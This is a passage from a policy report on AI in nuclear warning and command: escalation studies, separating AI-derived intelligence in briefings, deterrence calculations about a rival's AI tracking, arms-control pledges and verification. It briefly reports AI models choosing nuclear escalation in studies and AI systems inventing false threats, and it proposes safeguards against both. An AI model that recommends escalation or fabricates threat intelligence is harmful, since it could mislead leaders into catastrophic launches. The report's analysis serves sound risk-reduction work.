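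The two studies give very different impressions of how readily models use nuclear weapons. In the benchmark, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap. Models behave differently when they answer a single multiple-choice question than when they play a long contest that rewards escalation, and neither test resembles a model with access to classified files briefing a president. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. The studies are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would advise, though they provide good evidence that its advice could depend on details the leader never sees.

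The report should therefore contain evidence and judgements about what is happening, but no actions recommended by a model. If planners use AI to generate options, they can put them in a separate document, reviewed by people, for the leader to read after hearing the evidence. Staff should also remove a model's recommendations before analysts see its output, because an analyst who has just read "prepare to strike" may interpret the next ambiguous photograph differently.

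### Minutes lost and minutes gained

Critics of separation can object that a leader under attack doesn't need a long explanation of sources. If officers hold back an AI-derived alarm until a person has checked it, or if the leader discounts it because of its label, the leader may respond to a true warning too late. The *Vincennes* case shows that disregarding a correct machine can be disastrous.

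Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that faster early-warning analysis could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, but she also warns that operators may have too little time or information to challenge a wrong answer. Vaddi says in ChinaTalk that a few minutes matter a lot.

Suppose AI cuts the officers' five-minute assessment in the timeline to one minute. The leader then joins the call at minute 6 instead of minute 10 and has 12 minutes instead of eight. Reading out where the judgement came from takes nine seconds. If the software has already recorded the origins, separating human from AI-derived intelligence uses little of the four minutes gained.

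However, the radars cannot detect the missiles until about minute 10, so the faster system would give the leader an unconfirmed alarm four minutes before the second sensor could support or contradict it. The leader could use those minutes to wait or question the evidence, but it would be dangerous if advisers treated them as a chance to launch sooner. A procedure could prevent this by forbidding staff to ask for a launch decision before the radars have had time to report.

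An alarm that only an AI system supports should reach the leader as fast as any other, with a label saying that no other source supports it, while officers search for independent evidence. Sending the label with the alarm causes no delay. A rule that held the alarm back could hide a true warning, which could be disastrous.

There is some evidence that AI saves time, but it comes from targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that an American Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Planners choosing targets usually start from known locations, while warning officers must decide whether an attack is happening. No published exercise appears to have measured how many minutes AI saves in nuclear warning or how many minutes separate checking adds.

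A military could run an experiment with officers playing the leader. Half would receive a briefing that merged human and AI-derived intelligence, and half would receive one that separated them. Within the simulation, some attacks would be real and others would be false alarms. The organisers would record how long the officers took to decide, how often they launched in response to false alarms and how often they dismissed real attacks. They would need about 200 briefings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 20% to 10%. Former ministers and senior officials would be better stand-ins for a leader than cadets, but few governments could find 400 of them.

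## How uncertainty about a rival's AI weakens deterrence

A leader who hears an alarm has to judge both the evidence and the rival, including what the rival's AI can now do. AI that could find hidden weapons would upset crisis stability. A mistaken belief that a rival has such AI could also upset it, because stability depends partly on what leaders believe.

### Fear of being found

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that to destroy a submarine or mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it and track it until a weapon arrives. AI could help by sorting through satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound faster than people can. Shanahan warns that AI able to reliably locate submerged missile submarines could make a state less confident that it could retaliate.

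In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, brought AI and nuclear specialists together to discuss what might be possible by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that they disagreed about whether AI could let a state track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in training one model to fool another, thought that states would always be able to trick the trackers.

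Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising if a rival merely thinks it works, and that a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than a finished one. This is their main conclusion, and it holds whichever group was right. One possible reason is that the owner of an unfinished system may want to use it before the rival adapts, while the rival may want to act before the owner perfects it. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes their warning that even a modest improvement in combining data on enemy missiles might have a substantial effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also write that the "mere impression" of such a capability could undermine deterrence, but they cite Geist and Lohn for this, so their paper is not independent support.

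This fear has already led some analysts to recommend new weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued that the United States should consider road-mobile missile launchers in case AI and better sensors exposed its submarines. But a 2018 study from Tsinghua University in Beijing reported that China and Russia were increasingly worried about the tracking of mobile launchers. The American proposal would therefore add the kind of weapon that Chinese analysts considered at risk. Neither document shows that anyone has a working system for tracking submarines or mobile launchers.

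### Fear of missing an attack

Under launch on warning, a state depends on its warning system, and a false negative could cost it the ability to retaliate.

Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy from universities, military academies and weapons institutes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that these writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about failing to detect an attack. The review was preliminary and is now eight years old, and engineers who write technical papers do not set nuclear policy.

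Other Chinese sources also emphasise rapid response. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, stresses it and contains very little about false alarms. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, has said that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. American officials cite China's new missile silos as evidence that it is moving towards launch on warning. China's white paper of November 2025 lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities the country is building, but it also repeats the promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as Saalman notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). Launch on warning is compatible with that promise only if the warning is correct, because a launch in response to a false alarm would be a first use.

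Another Jamestown Foundation article argues that this shift gives Beijing a stronger reason to use AI on warning data. Su and colleagues caution that nobody has yet directly linked AI to any state's launch-on-warning plans, including China's.

The danger to other countries comes from the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose a lower alarm threshold would raise the share of attacks detected from 95% to 99%, but increase false alarms from one a decade to one a year. A state that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack might choose the lower threshold. Its rival would then face nine more false alarms each decade, any of which might lead the state to launch by mistake.

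Whether a state needs this posture depends on its forces. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, cites an analysis in which many American silo-based missiles survive a Russian strike. Because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos, the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack. A state with fewer missiles can't count on that result. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects the states least confident in their second strike to take the greatest risks with AI, but he says there is too little evidence to test this.

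### Doubt about how the rival's AI reads events

A country can trust its own weapons and still fear how a rival's AI will interpret them. If it moves launchers out of their garrisons as a precaution, a rival officer who has watched such moves for twenty years may see that the move is defensive, but a model trained on simulated attacks may label it as preparation for war. The country doesn't know how its rival trained the model or who checks the output, so it can't tell which precautions are safe to take.

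People have made such mistakes without AI. Acton argues in *Is It a Nuke?* that, before any launch, states have often been wrong or unsure about whether a rival's weapons were nuclear. He thinks these mistakes may be more dangerous than errors about missiles in flight because they can last much longer, which gives a government time to act on them.

A government that has very little time to assess an attack may be tempted to leave the judgement to software. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this short window as a significant incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI. If it did, India would have to worry about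 how the system might classify its missiles in so little time.

### Capabilities that lose their value once revealed

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not how accurately its AI model tracks a rival's launchers. If the state showed the rival how it finds them, the rival would learn how to hide them, for example by changing their routes or adding decoys. The state therefore has good reason to keep its method secret, but then it can't prove that its threat is real.

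It can't easily prove the opposite either. A state without a working tracker would deny having one, and so might a state that had one. If both kinds of state are equally likely to issue a denial, the denial is no evidence at all. A rival that put the chance at 30% before hearing it should still put it at 30% afterwards. Opening one laboratory wouldn't settle the matter, because a copy of the software could be running elsewhere. (Declarations and inspections can still help with narrower questions.)

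A secret capability can lose its value once a rival learns of it. For years during the Cold War, the US Navy could follow many Soviet submarines by their noise. John Walker, a navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow until 1985, helped the Soviet Union learn how easily its submarines could be tracked, and it built quieter ones. In 2020 Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argued that states are more willing to reveal a secret capability if they have others like it or expect the rival to struggle to counter it. By that reasoning, a state would be less willing to reveal an AI tracking model that a rival could defeat with a new paint scheme.

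### When striking first looks better

An invented example shows how belief in a rival's AI could push a frightened leader towards a first strike. Suppose the leader thinks there is a chance *p* that the rival is about to attack, and a chance *q* that the rival can find the leader's hidden forces. An attack would bring a loss of 100 if the rival can find those forces and 60 if it can't. Striking first would bring a loss of 50 whatever the rival intended, because the rival would hit back with its remaining weapons.

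The expected cost of waiting is

*p* × [100*q* + 60(1 − *q*)] = *p*(60 + 40*q*)

Striking first looks better when this exceeds 50, which means when

*p* > 50 ÷ (60 + 40*q*)

| Belief that the rival can find one's forces | Expected loss if it attacks | Striking first looks better once the chance of attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 78% |
| 50% | 80 | 63% |
| 90% | 96 | 52% |

For a leader who thinks an attack is 60% likely, the expected loss from waiting is 38.4 in the top row, 48 in the middle row and 57.6 in the bottom row. The leader therefore waits in the first two cases and strikes in the third, even though the rival may have done nothing except boast about its software.

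Distrust of the rival's warning system raises *p* as well. Suppose the leader sees a 40% chance of a deliberate attack and, failing that, a 25% chance that the rival's AI will misread events and provoke one. Then *p* is 1 − (0.6 × 0.75), or 55%. At that level, striking first looks better if the leader is also 90% sure that the rival can find the hidden forces.

The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear adds to the other's. Suppose both sides hold the same belief about the other's tracking, but neither knows how frightened the other is and each treats every level of fear from 0 to 100% as equally likely. At a 10% belief in tracking, the rival strikes if its fear is above 78%, so the chance of attack is 22%, which is 56 points below the level at which striking first looks better. At a 50% belief, the chance is 38% and the margin is 25 points. At 90%, the chance is 48% and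 the margin is only four points. An ambiguous event, such as a precautionary alert, that raised both sides' estimates by five points could then persuade both governments to strike.

The example depends heavily on the loss assigned to a first strike. At 50, striking first is less damaging than suffering an attack even when one's forces survive it, which would not be true against a rival with a secure second strike. If the loss were 90, a leader who saw a 50% chance that the rival's tracking works would never strike first, because *p* would have to exceed 100%.

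Leaders also have more than two options. They can send submarines to sea, disperse launchers, call the rival or wait another hour, and some of these steps lower *p* or *q*. The model treats *p* and *q* as separate, although a rival that can find a country's forces has more reason to attack. It also ignores deaths in other countries and the moral weight of starting a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the order of the outcomes in their payoff tables for an AI race matters more than the exact numbers, and the same is true here.

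History gives some reason to doubt that fear often leads to a first strike. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three wars since 1816 that began because one side expected an imminent attack, and none of them was nuclear. The calculation supports only the claim that leaders who do think this way would need less suspicion to strike if they believed more strongly in a rival's tracking ability.

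### What AI tracking can do now

The fear would be better founded if AI could already track hidden launchers. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight, so by impact it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres, though roads and terrain narrow the area. An attacker therefore needs almost continuous tracking, or weapons that can correct their course in flight. Submarines are even harder to track because seawater blocks light and most radio waves. Better AI can find faint patterns in sensor data, but it can't recover signals that the sensors didn't record.

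In 2026, two companies in Hangzhou, China, publicly claimed to have tracked American forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, published about five weeks into the war, describes how they used AI and open-source data to do this. One of them, MizarVision, was founded in 2021 and holds a certificate that Chinese firms need to supply the military. Social media users circulated its images of the pre-war build-up, which showed two aircraft carrier groups heading to the Middle East and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

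On its website, the company even says that it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time". A firm that could do this might also be able to follow other kinds of launchers, but the newspaper found no independent support for the claim.

Jing'an Technology, the other firm, published what it said was a recording of two American B-2 stealth bombers communicating during the first strikes on Iran. It claimed that against AI there was "no absolute 'stealth'". B-2s can carry nuclear weapons, so the claim bears directly on deterrence. However, the firm later deleted the recording, and intercepting a conversation does not necessarily reveal where an aircraft is. Jing'an also said that it had followed more than 100 warships and recorded more than 100,000 movements in a few days.

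US officials and former intelligence analysts told the newspaper they doubted the firms could penetrate stealth communications. Some analysts suspected exaggeration more generally, because the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had caught Beijing off guard. MizarVision says it tracked the build-up months before the operation. Both accounts could be true, because a company can count ships correctly without knowing what they are about to do.

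Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that Chinese intelligence felt under pressure and that one way to respond was to have companies advertise how much they could see. Other Americans took the firms more seriously. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that such companies would strengthen China's ability to contest American forces in a crisis. One official worried more about the firms' intentions than about their current abilities.

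MizarVision appears to combine commercial satellite images with the radio signals that aircraft and ships broadcast to avoid collisions. A person familiar with its platform said it had no real-time access to American imaging satellites. Combining images and signals this way works well for cataloguing aircraft carriers and parked aircraft, but it reveals very little about a submerged submarine or a launcher under trees.

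These cases are evidence about commercial products. A navy with a working submarine detector would probably keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence against secret systems. Chinese experts still disagree about how well remote sensing works under water, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

### The case that uncertainty restrains

Edward Geist, who also co-wrote the RAND study, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may favor the side that is hiding over the side that is searching. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book describes his idea of "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar tricks. Geist thinks that basic limits on reasoning under uncertainty make complete awareness of a battlefield impossible, and that faster computers will not remove those limits. Lin's (2025) review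 of the book is headed "More Data Is Not the Answer".

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and 900 decoys, and a rival's AI flags 95% of the launchers and 20% of the decoys. The rival then has 275 targets, only 95 of them real. If AI-designed decoys fool the rival's AI half the time, the number of targets rises to 545. The rival would have to fire at all of them and would still miss the five launchers its AI didn't flag.

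Even without decoys, an attacker needs almost perfect results to destroy every launcher. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At 99%, it is still only about 37%. A shared weakness, such as a stolen patrol plan, would improve the attacker's chances, but no leader could be sure of having found one.

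The first-strike example gives a similar result if striking first can fail. Suppose it brings a loss of 50 if it works and 100 if it fails, with an even chance of each, for an expected loss of 75. At a 90% belief in the rival's tracking, striking first looks better only above 75 ÷ 96, or 78%. This is the same threshold as in the original example at a 10% belief. In this case, doubt about whether one's own attack will work fully offsets the added fear of the rival's tracking.

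Some Chinese writers are also optimistic. Saalman reports that the 2018 Tsinghua study suggested better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other, and that a country could protect its missiles by strengthening its silos.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Their argument concerns AI that doesn't yet exist, whereas an attacker already has to overcome the decoys and the numbers.

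Geist has the better case on whether a disarming strike would succeed, but he is less convincing about what leaders will believe. His earlier work with Lohn explains why their beliefs matter. Doubt that its own attack would work encourages a country to hold back, but if it doubts that its forces would survive an attack, it has reason to act quickly. The same deception can cause both doubts. Fakes and false signals also make it harder for a country to see that its rival is not attacking.

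The restraint also depends on leaders recognising their uncertainty. Horowitz describes "hype periods" in which people think a new technology works better than it does, often followed by periods in which they trust it too little. A leader in a hype period may attack, relying on a tracker that doesn't work. Horowitz therefore thinks the optimists and the pessimists could both be right, at different stages in the same technology's development.

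### Automated nuclear threats

A state could also exploit uncertainty by announcing that a machine will launch its missiles. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. If sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the system could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

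In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked his forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

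They ran the experiment three times:

| Sample | Believed chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for a NATO attack |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed an attack, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
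| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About nine points lower with automation |

In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that a computer would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect. Automation also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points in the first experiment. It did not significantly change how threatening participants found Russia or whether they wanted more military spending, perhaps because those figures were already high. The politicians did not think automation made an accident more likely.

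*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a popular article by the same researchers, says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This describes the first public sample well, but the politicians became more willing to back down without finding the threat more credible.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The politicians may have been less sure of their 39% estimate when a machine was in control, or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. If the first explanation is right, uncertainty restrained the country defending an ally and helped the aggressor, so uncertainty can keep the peace in one crisis but help an invader in another.

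Participants in the experiments read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was switched on, but in a real crisis a government might have only the rival's word. The researchers suggest that a state could make the claim more believable with a demonstration, a public commitment or private messages. But a demonstration would show only that the system could work, not that it was switched on during a crisis. Another limitation is that the politicians read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

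### How to report a rival's AI capability

Analysts can easily add to the fear of a rival's AI when they describe it, because overstating a threat is safer for their careers than missing one. In the Soviet RYAN programme, officers who knew which answer their superiors wanted tended to supply it. In the late 1950s, American analysts projected that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, they had cut their estimate of the number in service to between 10 and 25.

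A good report therefore separates what people have seen from what they have inferred and what the rival claims, and then gives a range. Suppose a leader asks whether China can follow moving missile launchers, and the only new evidence comes from MizarVision. The range in this example is invented:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Seen | The firm's images show carrier groups at sea and aircraft at named bases. |
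| Inferred | It probably combines commercial satellite images with ship and aircraft signals. This would not allow continuous tracking of a launcher. |
| Claimed | The firm says it can follow American medium-range missiles in real time. It sells such services and gains from being believed. |
| Range | There is a 5–30% chance that China can keep a moving launcher in view for 30 minutes. Most of the upper part reflects possible secret systems. |

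In the first-strike example, with a 5% belief that China can do it, striking first looks better only if the leader thinks an attack is more than 81% likely. With a 30% belief, that threshold is 69%. A leader who thinks an attack is 60% likely would therefore wait for any belief between 5% and 30%. If the analyst reported only the worst case, that China can certainly do it, the threshold would fall to 50% and the same leader would have a reason to strike.

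The analyst should also explain what each kind of source can show. Saalman finds that the United States publishes far more than China about AI in its nuclear forces, and that India says very little. Counting official documents would therefore measure openness more than capability. Technical journals and industry reports allow a more even comparison, but a paper about a tracking method doesn't show that anyone has deployed it.

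Analysts need to estimate how well a rival's leaders think their AI works separately from how well it actually works. If a tracker works 10% of the time but the general in charge thinks it works 90% of the time, the danger of an attack may be closer to what it would be if the general were right. Evidence of what leaders believe comes from different sources, such as speeches, budgets, exercises and intercepted conversations.

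Forecasts need wider ranges than estimates of the present. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a related contest between states that secretly try to build nuclear weapons and states that try to detect them. They assume that AI steadily improves the tools for building and hiding a bomb, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. The range of plausible outcomes widens every year. If an analyst gives a range of 5–30% for both today and 2031, the 2031 range is probably too narrow.

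The report should also name the evidence that would change the estimate. For example, repeated photographs of the same moving launcher, taken minutes apart, should raise the estimate sharply, while another promotional claim on a company website should hardly change it.

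## What nuclear states can promise and prove to each other

States could reduce some of the uncertainty about each other's AI by explaining how they use it in nuclear decisions. So far, a few have promised that humans will stay in control. If such a promise covers only the decision to launch, it would do little about mistakes in the intelligence, such as the false report on the Chinese ship.

### What each state has said

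In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises them, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. In it, they promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. A later summit in Seoul on military AI produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action, whose nuclear paragraph closely follows the 2022 wording. Su and colleagues list the nuclear-armed states that endorsed the blueprint. Then, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

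| State | Public commitment | Does it cover intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | 2022 paper, September 2024 blueprint | Yes, through the word "informing" |
| United States | The same two texts, and the November 2024 statement | Yes in the first two, no in the third |
| Pakistan | September 2024 blueprint | Yes, through "informing" |
| China | November 2024 statement | No, only the decision to use the weapons |
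| Russia | No official pledge known, though its experts broadly favour human control | – |
| India | No official pledge known, though retired officers have called for human oversight | – |
| Israel and North Korea | None known | – |

Even the broader wording is weak. Shanahan points out that the 2022 paper never mentions AI. The Chinese ship report would also have passed the paper's test, since a human analyst wrote it and human officers planned the boarding. It would also have met the standard that General Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, gave the Senate in March 2025, that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

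The United States has also dropped the broader wording once. According to Shanahan, the original draft of the American-led political declaration on military AI included it. The final version, published in November 2023, does not mention nuclear weapons.

States also disagree on what "human control" and "NC3" mean. Some may take human control to mean that a person must approve each action, and others that a person supervises and can step in. Su and colleagues add that China uses the term NC3 mainly for software and applications in its technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness and planning. A treaty promising "human control of NC3" might therefore cover warning intelligence under the American definition but not under the Chinese one. In IPS's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), Vladislav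 Chernavskikh, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, says that a formal definition by the nuclear-weapon states would be one of the first steps towards reducing the risk.

### The United Nations and the great powers

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, the non-binding *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It names AI hallucinations as a possible cause of accidental nuclear use, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice.

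The resolution goes further than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers warning as well as launch orders. But its demand applies only to NC3, and much of the intelligence that reaches a nuclear briefing comes from outside NC3.

The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, says that all nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, and so must India and Pakistan if the commentary counts all nine nuclear-armed states.

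Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quotes their own pledge. It also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which nuclear-armed states usually resist, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote against human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote as consistent with Washington's general outlook on advanced AI. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes a cautious move towards lower risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

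The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reports that Mexico, which proposed the resolution, was still campaigning in November to keep AI from making decisions about weapons of mass destruction. It is unclear whether any nuclear-armed state has changed its position since the 2025 vote. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of the weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend their conference, according to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026).

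The parties to the NPT held a review conference in the spring of 2026. In a paper on emerging technologies submitted beforehand, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states, warned that anti-satellite weapons could threaten NC3. It is unclear whether the parties agreed on any wording about AI.

The United States, China and Russia do not appear to have an agreement on AI-derived intelligence. Experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states discussed AI at an online meeting in June 2024, but such meetings do not bind their governments. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Other talks on military AI have produced few binding commitments. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened a November agreement on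 autonomous weapons. The agreement left open whether future rules would be legally binding.

### Why a missile is easier to inspect than software

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used radiation detectors to tell them apart. The SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead. Inspectors could measure this pattern without opening the missile or learning how the warheads worked.

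The method worked because the Soviet Union could not easily disguise the neutrons, and an SS-25 missile was still an SS-25 after the inspection. Software is much easier to copy and change. Over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, staff could copy a 500-gigabyte AI model in under seven minutes. They could also replace the model an inspector had examined as soon as the inspector left.

An inspector could compute a cryptographic hash of the model on a computer and compare it with one the state had declared earlier. A match would show that the computer held the declared model at that moment, but not which model analysts were using in another building. Finding out how the model behaves would require testing it on realistic data, and the most realistic data are secret. Inspectors could also examine the model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz say that such methods cannot yet give evidence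 that all experts would accept.

A promise to check AI-derived intelligence is even harder to verify because it concerns how analysts work inside their own offices. An inspector would have to watch a rival's analysts compare AI summaries with the original intercepts, and no intelligence service would allow that. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) say of human control in general that there would be "no simple way to verify" the pledges even if every nuclear state made one.

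Verification matters most when cheating brings an advantage. A state that hides banned missiles gains power over a rival that has destroyed its own, but a state that secretly stops checking its AI-derived intelligence mostly endangers itself. The exception is under launch on warning, when a state might skip the checks to save time and launch its missiles before they are destroyed, or because it thinks its rival has already skipped them. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) warns that fear of falling behind could push states to adopt systems that nobody has shown to be reliable.

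Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal arms control on AI. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), sponsored by the US State Department, also proposed such measures for nuclear command. The European Leadership Network goes further and wants states to halt the riskiest uses of AI until they have agreed on how to assess the dangers. As with other limits on software, a state could secretly ignore the halt, and if the technology worked, the side that complied would be at a disadvantage.

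### National fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of how a state's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States held one in the early 1990s. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that every nuclear-armed state needs a new kind of review because AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier ones. Those reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately.

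To examine AI-derived intelligence, reviewers would need access to offices outside NC3. They could take ten judgements from recent nuclear briefings and trace each back to its original evidence, noting every point where software changed the wording or selected what people read. If they could not trace three of the ten, that would be useful for the state to know, whether or not a rival believed the review.

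A rival would learn only that the review had taken place. The government could appoint friendly reviewers, exclude its intelligence agencies from the review or ignore the findings. Publishing the reviewers' names, the scope of their work and the number of recommendations carried out would make a sham harder to maintain without revealing a particular weakness. The services that would have to open their files are the most likely to object. A government may also fear that a leaked finding would show an enemy where to attack.

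### Published standards and a numerical limit

The United States already publishes some of its rules on sourcing intelligence and on telling recipients about the use of AI. If other nuclear states did the same, each could compare its rivals' rules with later evidence, such as contracts, exercises and leaks. A published rule is weak evidence of what staff do, because a secret waiver can cancel it. It still has some value, since officials who break a public rule risk being exposed by their colleagues.

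The General Assembly resolution asks for published policies, and Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, supports shared technical standards in the IPS article. Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. One good reason for caution is that a standard giving the exact score at which a classifier raises an alarm would help an attacker stay below it. States could avoid this by publishing how they test a system and keeping its settings secret.

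Saltini and Pan want a standard for results instead of methods. They borrow the idea from nuclear power regulation. In 1986, American regulators decided that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit on the probability of accidental launch, such as one in ten million per year. Each state could choose its own technology and safeguards as long as the total risk stayed below the limit.

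Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which multiplies the chances that successive safeguards fail. Suppose that AI invents two threats a year. Backup software misses one in 100 of them, officers who check the sensor data miss one in 100 of those, and the leader orders a launch in one in 100 of the remaining cases. The risk is

2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000002 a year

or two in a million, which is 20 times the suggested limit. If the officers simply accept the software's verdict half the time, the second 0.01 becomes 0.5 and the risk rises to one in 10,000 a year, or 1,000 times the limit. The calculation can therefore show a government which safeguard to improve first.

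Such a risk estimate can't prove much to a rival. Nobody knows how often leaders act on false alarms, so a government would have to use many numbers no better founded than the invented ones above. Experience can't supply the proof either. A state would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below one in ten million, by the same rule that applies to software tests. A state could also cheat by choosing favourable estimates, or choose them without meaning to. Saltini and Pan accept that the risk may turn out to be impossible to quantify with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

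### Notice of incidents

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents that might cause a nuclear explosion. The agreement also covers unidentified objects on missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, when they could create a risk of nuclear war. States could agree to give notice of false alarms and false intelligence reports caused by AI as well. China appears to have learned of the ship report from CNN, months after the event. A prompt private notice might have reassured China that the preparations to board had been a mistake, or at least given it a chance to ask questions.

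An admission of failure is fairly believable because it is embarrassing. It would prove that the state had detected at least one error and was willing to report it. Silence would prove much less. Suppose a rival thinks there was a 50% chance of a serious incident this year, and a 30% chance that the state would report one if it happened. A year without a notice should lower the rival's estimate only from 50% to 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41%.

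The easiest way to cheat is to define "caused by AI" narrowly, for example by blaming the analyst who copied out the chatbot's answer. A state could also send a false notice that blames faulty software after deliberately testing a rival's defences. The notice should therefore include facts that the rival can check against its own records, such as the time, the place and the forces that moved.

Fujimoto and Benz cite work by Michael Horowitz and others that favours openness between leading AI countries about military research. Intelligence services have a reason to oppose notices of failures, since a full account could reveal what they had intercepted. A short notice that omits the source would protect the services better but give the rival less to check.

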